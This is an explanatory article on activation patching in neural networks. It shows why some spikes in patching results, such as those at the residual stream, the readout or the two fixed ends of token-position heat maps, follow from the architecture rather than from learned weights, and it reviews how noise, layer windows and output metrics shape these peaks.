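# Architectural bottlenecks and learned mechanisms in activation patching results

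## What activation patching measures and what a spike could mean

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding state from a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this at every layer, or at every word of the input, gives a curve or heat map of effects, and researchers tend to interpret a spike as the location of a mechanism. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by studying its internals. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the field's primary tool. Activation patching is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation, though some writers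 reserve those names for particular variants.

Spikes that look identical on the plot can have different causes. Some reflect something the network learned, but others would appear in any network with the same architecture, whatever its training, because everything that reaches the output has to pass through that point.

### Wiring, weights and the parts of a transformer

One can draw a neural network's calculation as a graph. Each node is an activation, a number or list of numbers that the network computes between input and output. An arrow runs from one node to another when the network uses the first directly to compute the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this graph as a causal graph in the statistician's sense, so setting one node to a chosen value and observing the output counts as an experiment on the network.

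The designer draws the arrows before training starts. Training then sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each step does with its inputs. The weights determine how strong each route is, and can reduce an arrow's effect to almost nothing by multiplying whatever comes along it by a number near zero. They cannot add an arrow that the designer left out, so a missing route is a fact about the wiring and holds for every setting of the weights.

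Most of the published patching work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a patching tool for people without a machine-learning background, give the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token position holds a vector, and a stack of layers changes that vector step by step. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Every layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part (often called an MLP), and each of them adds its output to the vector:

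state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and does no processing of its own. Copying the residual stream at layer 20 therefore copies the combined output of every layer up to that point, not just layer 20.

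Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head takes information from the residual stream at some positions and adds it to the residual stream at another. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. In language models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. So the architecture, not the input, determines which internal states were available to produce a given state, as Lincroft and colleagues put it.

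The readout is the vector at the final token position after the last layer. The model turns it into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The rest of the network affects this prediction only through the readout.

### One experiment, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the standard example of two landmark prompts: "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome". The experiment has three runs. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its internal states. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it the Colosseum prompt and records the output. The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again,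 but the researcher overwrites the state at one chosen site with the stored state from the clean run. That site might be the residual stream at the last token of the landmark's name after some layer. Everything after the site then runs as usual on the altered state. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

In Lincroft and colleagues' example, copying the state at "Tower" after layer 20 into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

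To put a size on such an effect one needs an output measure. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The total effect, T, is this measure in the clean run minus the same measure in the corrupted run, so it records how far changing the whole prompt moves the answer. The patching effect, G, is the measure in the patched run minus the measure in the corrupted run, when the researcher has copied the whole state at the site. Recovery is G divided by T. The logits in this table are invented for the purpose of illustration:

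| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Eiffel Tower) | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Corrupted (Colosseum) | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Patched (Colosseum, one state copied) | 14 | 11 | 3 |

T is 5 − (−3) = 8. G is 3 − (−3) = 6. Recovery is 6/8, or 75%, so copying one state moved the answer three quarters as far as changing the entire prompt does. *Test, then Route* (2026) uses the same ratio at each layer for copies of the residual stream at the last token. Recovery usually falls between 0 and 100%, but it can fall outside that range. Mixing states from two runs creates a combination that neither run produced, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports a recovery of about 120% for one such mixture.

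A positive G can also come from damage alone. If the copied state merely scrambled the calculation in the example and left the two logits equal, the difference would be 0, G would be 3 and recovery would be 37.5%, even though it had conveyed nothing about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn of this false positive in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and advise looking at the individual logits. In the table, the "Paris" logit rose by 4 and the "Rome" logit fell by 2, so damage alone is a poor explanation. *Test, then Route* guards against the same problem by counting an answer as flipped only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability.

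Despite this weakness, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. Layers add their outputs together, so their effects on the logits also roughly add. But a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the logit's starting value, so a plot of probabilities can jump at a layer where the logit difference rises only modestly.

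The choice of prompts matters as much as the measure. Copying a state that is the same in both runs changes nothing, so the experiment doesn't detect what the two prompts have in common. The two landmark prompts, for example, don't show how the model recognises English or how it settles on a place name as the kind of word to come next. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version to isolate the language of the text, or contrasting "the country of" with "the city of" to isolate which attribute of the landmark the model retrieves. A spike in a patching curve concerns the difference between the prompts in the pair, or pairs, used to produce it.

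### The reverse direction, and ablation

The patching described so far copies a clean state into the corrupted run, which practitioners call denoising. It tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising instead copies a corrupted state into the clean run to see whether the right answer disappears, which tests whether the state it replaces is necessary to keep the behaviour.

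Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising any piece of this circuit breaks it, so noising finds the head, the neuron and both word vectors. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring only the head's output or only "Peace" does not help, because the neuron needs both words. Restoring the neuron works because its stored value already contains the contribution of everything before it. Copying any late state does the same on a larger scale. It brings along the results of all the earlier steps that fed into that state, and their effect is attributed to the patched site.

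If two heads are redundant, so that either can do the job alone, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one changes nothing because the other still works. Something similar happens in real networks, where some heads take over when a researcher disables another. They compensate only partially, by about 70% in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

Ablation needs no second prompt. The researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks how the network's performance changes. This test is less specific than patching because it removes everything the component contributed on that input, including its part in recognising English or predicting a place name. It can also put the network into states that no ordinary text would produce, which makes it hard to tell a component's specific role from general disruption. A layer can therefore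 have a large ablation effect and a small G, or the reverse. G here always means the effect of copying clean states into a corrupted run.

### What a spike can support

Researchers use spikes in G to support three claims of increasing strength: that information about the difference between the prompts passes through the site, that the relevant computation happens there, and that training put it there. G alone is evidence only for the first claim.

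Activation patching can show where information is in a model without showing which circuit uses it. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives a well-studied example, the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the language model GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". In the corrupted sentence Mary does the giving, so the answer becomes "John". Patching the residual stream one position at a time has a large effect at the second mention of the giver in the early layers, and then at the last token from around layers 7 and 8. Researchers know from other work that the model detects the repeated name at its second mention and then moves the result to the end. But Nanda notes that the plot would fit a different circuit equally well, one in which attention moves the name itself to the last position and the model compares it with the earlier names there.

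Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an internal state changes the refusal rate, a researcher may conclude that intervening on that state affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the state is the refusal mechanism. The size of an effect may also depend on other components. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that a head whose output moves the logit difference by 0.5 may no longer do so once an earlier head has changed, and that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether it will.

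The third claim is even harder to establish because the clean, corrupted and patched runs all use the same weights. G compares inputs and states, and no comparison among the three runs can show what a network with different weights would have done.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy weights instead of activations. They hold the prompt fixed and move the weights of single components from a model trained to follow instructions into the base model it came from. They then check how far this restores an internal state associated with following the instruction. The components whose weights restored it most were in early layers, whereas heads in the middle layers mainly gathered and passed on their signals. Those middle heads can look important in activation patching even if the instruction training changed little of substance in their own weights. This is evidence that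 a state at one place in the model can matter because of weights elsewhere. It does not separate the effects of training from those of architecture, though, because both models had the same architecture and had already gone through ordinary language training.

### Would the same spike appear with other weights?

That separation requires a more drastic comparison, which keeps the architecture but changes the weights and checks whether the same spike appears. The new weights have to come from a network that lacks the claimed mechanism. Two copies of a model trained from different starting points might share a spike because they learned the same solution or because they have the same architecture, and comparing them doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

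A spike has three possible sources, which can combine. The first is the architecture. Copying the readout gives 100% recovery in any transformer, trained or untrained, whose answer differs between the two prompts, because the next-token prediction depends on nothing else. The second is learned weights. In Nanda's example, the effect moves to the last token at layers 7 and 8. Nothing in the architecture requires the move to happen there, so its location reflects what this network learned.

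The remaining source of a spike is the patching method. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of five neighbouring feed-forward layers in the language model GPT-2 XL, on factual prompts like the one about the Eiffel Tower, and compared two ways of corrupting the input. Adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens gave a clear peak around layer 16. Replacing the subject with another one, as in the Colosseum prompt, gave a much fainter peak. Across different group sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high. The network's wiring and weights were the same throughout, so the noise clearly contributed to the peak's height, though Zhang and Nanda do not go as far as calling the result an illusion. Other methods train a search for the most effective part of a state, and Tanyel and Ayvaz find that this training can inflate the effect beyond what copying the whole state produces.

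A check for one source of a peak can leave the others untested. Using a replacement prompt instead of noise can reveal that a peak depended on the noise, but the model's architecture is unchanged, so any part of the peak that the architecture guarantees will remain.

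## Points that every route to the output must pass through

If everything that differs between the two prompts has to pass through a site on its way to the output, copying the whole state there recovers 100% of the effect, whatever the weights are. The result at such a site can therefore be predicted from the architecture before running the experiment.

### Ten branches and a sum

Suppose the input feeds ten parallel branches, one node adds up their outputs, and a last step doubles the sum. Each branch outputs 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean input. The network therefore outputs 0 in the corrupted run and 20 in the clean run, so T is 20.

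Copying one branch's clean value into the corrupted run makes the sum 1 and the output 2, a recovery of 2/20, or 10%. Copying the clean value of the sum makes the output 20, a recovery of 100%. On a bar chart, the sum's bar would be ten times as tall as any branch's. The sum only adds the branches together, but someone who didn't know the architecture might think the network does its most important work there.

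The wiring is the same throughout the next table, but the calculation varies. In the second row, the branches have unequal weights and output 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −3 on the clean input. In the third row, every branch outputs 1 again, but the last step squares the sum instead of doubling it.

| Network | T | Recovery from one branch | Recovery from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal branches, sum doubled | 20 | 10% each | 100% |
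| Unequal branches, sum doubled | 10 | from −60% to 80% | 100% |
| Equal branches, sum squared | 100 | 1% each | 100% |

A negative recovery means that copying the branch moves the output away from the clean answer. With random weights, the branches' shares would differ with every draw but still sum to 100%. The only exception is a draw in which the contributions cancel exactly. Recovery is then undefined because it divides by T, which is zero.

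So the spike at the sum comes from the wiring and would appear even before training. Training determines how the effect divides among the branches. It also determines the size of T, so in a chart in raw output units, the height of the bar at the sum depends on the weights. That height is the effect of changing the whole input and gives no information about the summing node in particular.

### The identity and its proof

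Tanyel and Ayvaz call a site a cut for a pair of prompts if the output depends only on the states at that site and on "side inputs" that are the same in both runs. The side inputs are the weights, the numbering of the token positions and the attention mask, which determines which positions each position can attend to. They use "complete cut" for two such sites in a transformer, the full set of positions at one layer and the readout. The same reasoning applies to any site that every route from the changed input to the output passes through. A partial cut is a site that some of these routes bypass, such as a single branch in the example.

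The proof that G = T at a complete cut takes three lines. Write *s* for the states at the site, *c* for the side inputs and *F* for everything the network computes after the site, including the output measure:

clean run: *F*(*s*_clean, *c*)

corrupted run: *F*(*s*_corrupted, *c*)

patched run: *F*(*s*_clean, *c*)

The patched run is the corrupted run with *s*_clean in place of *s*_corrupted. Since *c* is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, the patched run's output is exactly the same as the clean run's. G and T both subtract the corrupted run's output, so they are equal.

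The weights after the site are part of *F*, and the proof requires only that they stay the same from run to run, so it applies to a network with random weights as well as to a trained one. It also holds for each pair of prompts, not just on average, and for every output measure, because the patched run reproduces the clean run's entire output.

Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the identity has precedents. In causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, it is the case in which the whole effect passes through that variable. They also checked their proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean version assumes that the site is a cut, so it confirms only that G = T follows from that assumption. Whether a particular model has a cut at a particular site depends on its architecture.

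### Where complete cuts occur

In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream at any layer, taken across all positions, is a complete cut, so a 40-layer model has 40 such sites in sequence. This requires each layer to use only the output of the layer before it. If late layers also read directly from a much earlier layer, information could bypass the layers in between.

The prompts must also have the same number of tokens, with corresponding positions lined up, and the same padding (the filler tokens that bring prompts in a batch to a common length). Otherwise the side inputs differ between the runs, or some states have no counterpart to replace. Prompts in real test sets often don't line up. Tanyel and Ayvaz used sentence pairs from CausalGym, a collection of 29 grammatical tasks for comparing patching methods. In the gender agreement tasks, corresponding words were at different positions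 in 62–66% of the pairs.

A complete cut can leave out positions whose states are identical in the two runs, because copying those states makes no difference. In a language model, this includes every position before the first changed token. At the input to the first layer, only the vectors of the changed tokens differ, so they form a complete cut on their own. Once attention has carried the difference to later positions, the changed positions are only a partial cut.

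Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a movie review in which two words, an adjective and a verb, determine whether Qwen2.5-0.5B goes on to call the movie great or terrible. Copying the state at either word after an early layer moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the model also used the other word, which still came from the corrupted prompt. The two words behave much like branches in the invented network, but the even split between them is specific to this model and sentence.

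The output of one layer's attention or feed-forward part is only a partial cut, even if the researcher copies it at every position, because the residual stream bypasses it. The readout is a complete cut at a single position.

The same reasoning applies to translation models that have an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a separate decoder, which writes the translation. If the decoder can access the source only through the encoder's output, and it starts from the same partial translation in both runs, then the encoder's output at all positions is a complete cut for a change in the source sentence.

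A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running state of fixed size, which holds everything it retains from earlier tokens. If two prompts differ only in an early word, the full recurrent state at any point after that word is a complete cut. The full state includes the state of every layer and any separate memory vector. If later words differ too, they also introduce differences between the two runs, so copying the earlier state no longer guarantees 100% recovery.

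### The U-Net's narrow middle

The identity does not depend on the bottleneck's width. The layers of a transformer usually all have the same width, and each is a complete cut. A U-Net, which researchers use mostly to outline objects in images, especially medical ones, has a very narrow middle that is not a complete cut. Its first half shrinks the image in stages and its second half enlarges it again. At each stage, a skip connection carries the first half's output directly to the matching stage of the second half, bypassing everything in between.

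Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, estimated how much information each layer of a U-Net contained about the input image. In a network with a single chain of layers, this amount cannot rise from one layer to the next, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output. In their U-Net, it rose early in training at the layers where the skip connections rejoin the main stream, because those connections had carried information around the middle layers.

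In *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders*, Guo (2026) trained U-shaped networks to reproduce grayscale images. One version had no skip connections, so everything specific to an image had to pass through the middle block of activations, which had an eighth of the image's height and width. Copying that whole block from one image's run into another's would therefore produce the first image's reconstruction.

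In another version, Guo kept the skip connections and fixed the middle block at zero. The network still reproduced images it had not been trained on. Its median error across eleven datasets was 0.071% of the images' variance around the average image, and its worst was 0.109%. Patching the middle block of this network would recover 0%, since the block is zero for every image, whereas patching it gives 100% when there is no way around it.

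A U-Net trained in the usual way could fall between these two extremes and rely on both routes. Its designer decides whether the bypass exists, but recovery at the middle would depend on how much the network had learned to use each route. Lee and Bajić found that not every skip connection is indispensable, since a U-Net trained without the topmost one reached the accuracy of the original. One trained without the top three had not caught up after 10,000 passes through the training images.

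### TabPFN-2.5 and recovery at every layer

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Given a set of rows with known labels and a new row, the model predicts the new row's label in one pass. In the simpler of two tasks, each row had three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, and its label was *a* × *b* + *c*. The researchers corrupted *b*. Then, for each of the 18 layers separately, they copied in the full residual stream after that layer from the clean run and measured how far the prediction recovered.

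Recovery was about 100% at every layer. Gupta and colleagues describe this as consistent with "a highly distributed representation" that preserves, throughout the network, enough information for the correct prediction.

Every route to the output passes through the full residual stream after a layer, so patching it had to give 100% recovery. Recovery would have been 100% whether the model stored the product *a* × *b* in a single number or spread it across many, and even if its weights had been random. The result is therefore not evidence for either a concentrated or a distributed representation. Every layer contained enough information for the prediction, as in any network with a single chain of layers, because later layers could not have produced the clean prediction if an earlier one had lost that information.

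Partial cuts can provide evidence of a distributed representation, and the same paper reports results from some. In the harder task, the label was the square of the sum of fifty features. The model groups these features into 34 blocks and uses one more block for the label. Gupta and colleagues copied the output of the attention between features, one block at a time, and recovery was near zero for every block at every layer. This is consistent with a calculation spread over many blocks, but it is not conclusive. The residual stream bypasses the copied output, so copying a block's output would also have little effect if attention added little to that block at that layer.

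The identity does not affect the paper's main results, which concern single attention heads. Each layer has three heads that move information between features. When a researcher copies or ablates one of them, information can still pass through the other two and the residual stream, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee 100% or any other result. In the simpler task, ablating one head in the first layer had about five times the effect of ablating any other head in any layer. In the harder task, the head with the same number again had the largest effect, but in the seventeenth layer.

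The three heads within a layer have identical connections, so their weights must explain why one matters more than the other two. Training may not be responsible for this difference, since heads with random weights would also differ from one another.

### Recoveries above 100%

At a partial cut, the identity neither determines the recovery nor sets an upper limit on it. In the invented network with unequal branches, copying only the five branches with positive outputs gives a sum of 11, an output of 22 and a recovery of 220%. The clean run's output is only 10 because three other branches lower the sum, but in the patched run those branches keep their corrupted value of 0.

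The recovery of about 120% that Tanyel and Ayvaz report in a real model is of this kind. They took movie reviews like the one above and copied the residual stream at the adjective and the verb together, leaving all other positions corrupted. In the language model Pythia-410m, recovery was 120.3% at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The lower ends of the 95% intervals were 104% or more, so the excess over 100% is unlikely to be due to chance. In six other models, recovery at the best layer was between 98.3% and 100.0%. In the token vectors entering the first layer, the same two positions are a complete cut, and recovery there was exactly 100% in every model.

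A recovery above 100% at a partial cut therefore means that also copying the remaining clean states would move the output back towards the corrupted answer, and it does not indicate an error. At a complete cut, copying the whole state always gives exactly 100%, although copying a specially trained part of it can give more.

### Using the identity to test code

Patching code is easy to get wrong, since the researcher has to store states at one point in a large program and insert them at the same point in a later run. The identity provides a test with a known answer. The researcher takes two prompts of equal length, copies the states at all positions of one layer from the clean run into the other run, and checks that the output matches the clean run's up to rounding. The identity holds for any weights, so the model can be tiny and untrained. Tanyel and Ayvaz test their software this way on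 small, randomly initialized models from each family it supports.

The test would catch a mistake involving a widely used software library from Hugging Face, which can return the states after every layer as a list. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the last entry, unlike the others, already includes the final rescaling that the model performs before it computes the logits. If someone inserted that entry as the last layer's raw output, the model would rescale it a second time, and the result at that layer would generally not be 100%.

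However, incorrect code can still pass the test. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code had swapped the lists of token positions for the two sentences, so in 19 of the 29 tasks it sometimes patched the wrong token. Copying every position of two equally long prompts would not have revealed this, because the two lists would have been identical. Code that replaced the patched run's output with the clean run's would also pass. A second check is to copy only the positions before the first changed token, which should have no effect.

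The identity also helps explain a puzzling result in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026). Marín gave language models a question followed by a one-token answer, either right or wrong. One question asked for the number to dial for an ambulance in the United States, followed by "911" or "999". Marín then copied the residual stream at one layer from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one, and measured how far the right token's logit recovered. Average recovery was near zero in LLaMA-2 13B and about 20% in the middle and late layers of Mistral 7B. In StableLM-2 1.6B it was around 100% or above at every layer, and 138% on a set of easier control questions.

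A patch at the first layer does not need to supply the later computation that produces the answer, because the later layers carry it out on the copied state. Recovery can also legitimately exceed 100% at a partial cut, as in Pythia-410m. Marín dismisses the StableLM-2 result as an artefact, arguing that a first-layer patch cannot supply the later computation and that recovery cannot legitimately exceed 100%, but neither reason holds in general.

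Whether this was a partial cut depends on which positions Marín patched, and the protocol note specifies the layer but not the positions. As Marín describes them, the two runs differ only in the appended answer, which is the last token. All earlier positions have the same states in both runs, so copying the last position has the same effect as copying all of them, and either way the site is a complete cut at every layer. A correct patch that included the last position would therefore recover exactly 100% in every model, at every layer and for every question, while one that left it out would recover exactly 0%.

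None of the three models fits. StableLM-2's averages are close to 100%, but its individual results have standard deviations of 74 to 89 percentage points when they should not vary at all. Marín is therefore probably right that the patch was faulty, and gives a better reason in the same note. The code organises StableLM-2's layers differently from the other models' layers, so it inserted states from near the end of the network at every layer.

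The results for LLaMA-2 and Mistral, which Marín accepts as valid, are just as hard to reconcile with the identity. Their averages are far from 100%, and their standard deviations of around 100 points don't fit a patch that left out the last position either. The two runs may have differed in more than the final token, or the code may have been wrong for these models too. Marín has released corrected code but had not yet rerun StableLM-2 with it. Marín also cautions that the near-zero averages do not rule out a localised mechanism that the method failed to detect. With these prompts, even a correct patch could not have detected one, because recovery would have been 100% at every layer.

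## Patching one token position: why the effect must move to the last token

Researchers usually copy the residual stream at one token position at a time and plot recovery as a heat map, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Most cells correspond to partial cuts, so the architecture does not determine their values. But it does determine the first and last columns, which differ, so the effect must move from one token to another in the layers between.

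### The two fixed ends

Suppose we run a decoder-only transformer, the usual kind of language model, on two prompts of equal length that differ in one token, which is not the last. At the input, only the changed token's vector differs between the runs, so it is a complete cut, and copying it from one run into the other gives 100% of the effect. Copying the vector at any other position gives 0%, because it is the same in both runs.

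After the last layer, the output depends only on the vector at the last position, so copying that vector gives 100% recovery and copying any other gives 0%. Recovery therefore has to fall from 100% to 0% at the changed token and rise from 0% to 100% at the last token as the layers progress. This happens with any weights, as long as the two prompts produce different outputs.

The weights determine what happens in between. The next table shows three invented networks, each with four layers and three positions: the changed token, a middle token and the last token. In network A, the attention in layer 2 moves all the relevant information to the last token. In network B, each layer moves a quarter of it to the last token. In network C, layer 1 moves the information to the middle token and layer 3 moves it on to the last. Each cell gives the percentage recovery at the changed, middle and last token,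 in that order.

| Copied after | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Layer 1 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 75 / 0 / 25 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Layer 2 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Layer 3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 25 / 0 / 75 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Layer 4 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The weights determine at what depth the effect moves to the last token, how abruptly it moves, and whether it passes through a third token first. However, some models limit how far back an attention layer can reach. If every layer had such a limit and the changed token lay beyond it, the architecture would force the effect to pass through a token in between.

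In these simple networks, the recoveries at each layer add up to 100%, but in a real model they don't have to. Patching either of two positions alone can recover 100% if each holds enough information for the answer, or 0% if the model needs both.

Nanda's plot for the sentence about John and Mary fits this pattern. Patching has a large effect at the giver's second mention in the earliest layers and at the last token in the final layers, and both effects were certain in advance. GPT-2 Small learned only how and where to move the information from the earlier token to the last one.

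### Why the map does not show feed-forward computation

The architecture also restricts what can change recovery from one layer to the next. A feed-forward part works on each position separately, so if the researcher copies the whole clean vector into a position just before it, the vector at that position just after it is also exactly the clean one. Copying the clean vector in just after the feed-forward part would have the same result. The feed-forward part therefore cannot raise or lower recovery at any position in this kind of patching, even if it does the decisive calculation.

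Every change between neighbouring layers of the map therefore comes from attention. Recovery at a position can rise because the copied vector now includes information that attention brought in from other positions during the clean run. It can fall because attention has already carried corrupted information from that position to others, where the patch can no longer replace it.

Suppose one model looks up the Eiffel Tower's city at the word "Tower" and then moves "Paris" to the last position. Another moves the landmark's identity to the last position and looks up the city there. If both move the information at the same layer, their patching maps are identical. The maps show when information moves between tokens, but not what the model computes before or after the move.

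### The early and late sites in causal tracing

The best-known map of this kind comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a method they called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and they repeated each run with ten different noise samples.

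They then restored one clean vector at a time and measured the probability of the right answer. This probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

The map had two areas of strong effects. The early site was at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. It peaked at layer 15 (counting from 0) with an effect of 8.7 points, or 47% of the total effect. An appendix gives a lower figure for the same peak, equivalent to 6.5 points or 35%. The late site was at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers. Meng and colleagues presented only the early site as a discovery. They called the late site "unsurprising" and noted in the appendix that restoring the last vector at the last token "naturally" brings back the original prediction.

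The fixed ends support that judgement. The late site must exist in any decoder-only transformer, and its effect at the last layer must equal the full 18.6 points. The largest effect in the map, more than twice the early peak, therefore gives no information about training.

The early site is only partly predictable from the architecture. Restoring all the subject's tokens at the input removes all the noise and recovers 100%, so the subject as a whole must have a large effect in the earliest layers. If the subject is a single token, restoring that token alone at the input must recover 100%. But the architecture doesn't require the effect for a longer name to gather at its last token, or to peak at layer 15. The last token is the only one in the name that can draw on all the others, though every later token in the prompt can also draw on the whole name.

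For some prompts in the same paper, the effect gathers elsewhere. When the model names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and some of the information seems to pass through "Media". When it names the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, "Electric" hardly matters. The architecture is the same for every prompt, so it cannot explain why the location of the effect differs between them.

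Meng and colleagues also checked whether the last subject token stood out only because it was the last token with noise. They added noise to the following token too, and the early site stayed where it was. They found a similar site in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 28 and 44 layers, and in smaller versions of GPT-2, though the peak was at different layers.

Meng and colleagues claimed more specifically that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall the fact at the last subject token, and that attention later carries it to the end of the prompt. The two sites would then lie on the same route. A map made by restoring whole vectors can't support the claim about recall, because feed-forward parts cannot change the map. They therefore also restored the outputs of the feed-forward and attention parts separately.

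Restoring the output of a single layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once. For feed-forward outputs, the effect at the last subject token reached 6.6 points, with the window centred on layer 17. For attention outputs, the effect was only 1.6 points at that token but about 8 points at the last token of the prompt, with the window centred on layer 32. Blocking paths through the feed-forward parts in a further test also pointed to the middle layers. These results do not show whether such peaks predict where one can edit a fact.

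### How noise, windows and measures shape a peak

The ends stay fixed when a second prompt replaces the noise, so the choice of corruption can only affect the results in between, including those at the early site.

At the early site, Zhang and Nanda found a much higher feed-forward peak when they corrupted the subject with noise than when they replaced it with another subject. They suspect that noise does more than remove the subject's identity. The model was not trained on such inputs, so they may also disrupt parts of it unrelated to the fact.

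Zhang and Nanda's evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and the task with John and Mary. Some attention heads in the late layers copy the right name to the output, and on clean prompts an average of 58% of their attention goes to that name. When the researchers replaced the second mention of the giver with the other name, these heads worked as usual, with the two names exchanged. When the researchers added noise to that mention instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct these late heads recovered 104% of the effect after a replacement but only 49% after noise.

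Meng and colleagues had tested several other kinds of noise and found similar patterns with smaller effects. But all their tests used noise, so they could not show how much the peak depended on using noise.

Noise can understate a peak as well as exaggerate it. Zhang and Nanda also gave GPT-J arithmetic problems with two worked examples and copied the output of one feed-forward layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers produced a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did, while for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. So one can't correct a noise-based plot by scaling it down by a fixed factor.

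Restoring several layers at once also smears a peak across neighboring layers. If only one layer mattered and each window covered ten layers, all ten windows containing that layer would show an effect, so the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide.

Restoring a window of layers together can also give a higher peak than adding up the effects of restoring each layer singly. Zhang and Nanda compared the two, using the same noise corruption and probability metric as Meng and colleagues. The peak was 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. With single layers, there was only a weak peak at layer 15.

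The invented network from the previous section, which squares the sum of its ten branches, shows how this can happen. Copying one branch recovers 1%, but copying five together recovers 25% rather than 5%. The larger effect is real, but it depends on the five branches together and cannot be divided among them. Restoring neighbouring layers also keeps corrupted information from re-entering through the layers in the window.

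Using probability as the measure adds to the effect, because probability does not rise evenly with the logit. Suppose each of five layers raises the right answer's logit by 1, relative to all other tokens, and the answer's probability starts at 1%. Any one layer alone raises the probability to 2.7%, but all five together raise it to 60%. This cannot be the whole explanation in GPT-2 XL, though, because the effect of patching a window of layers typically exceeded the sum of the single-layer effects by at least 20% across the combinations of measure and corruption that Zhang and Nanda tried.

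Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so restoring more layer outputs at a position brings the vector there closer to the clean one. Restoring a wide window of layers therefore partly measures how much the answer depends on that token, regardless of which layers are responsible.

Even the concentration on the last subject token depends on the measure. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of windows of five feed-forward layers at this token, and compared the total with that for the middle tokens of the subject:

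| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle subject tokens together had a larger effect than the last subject token. This weakens the claim that feed-forward layers act specifically at the last subject token. It does not refute the early site, which first appeared in a map of the effects of patching whole vectors.

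### Patches that produce a new answer

In the experiments so far, the patched run can move towards the clean answer or stay with the corrupted one. Prompts that differ in two respects allow a third outcome, which gives better evidence of what the model has learned.

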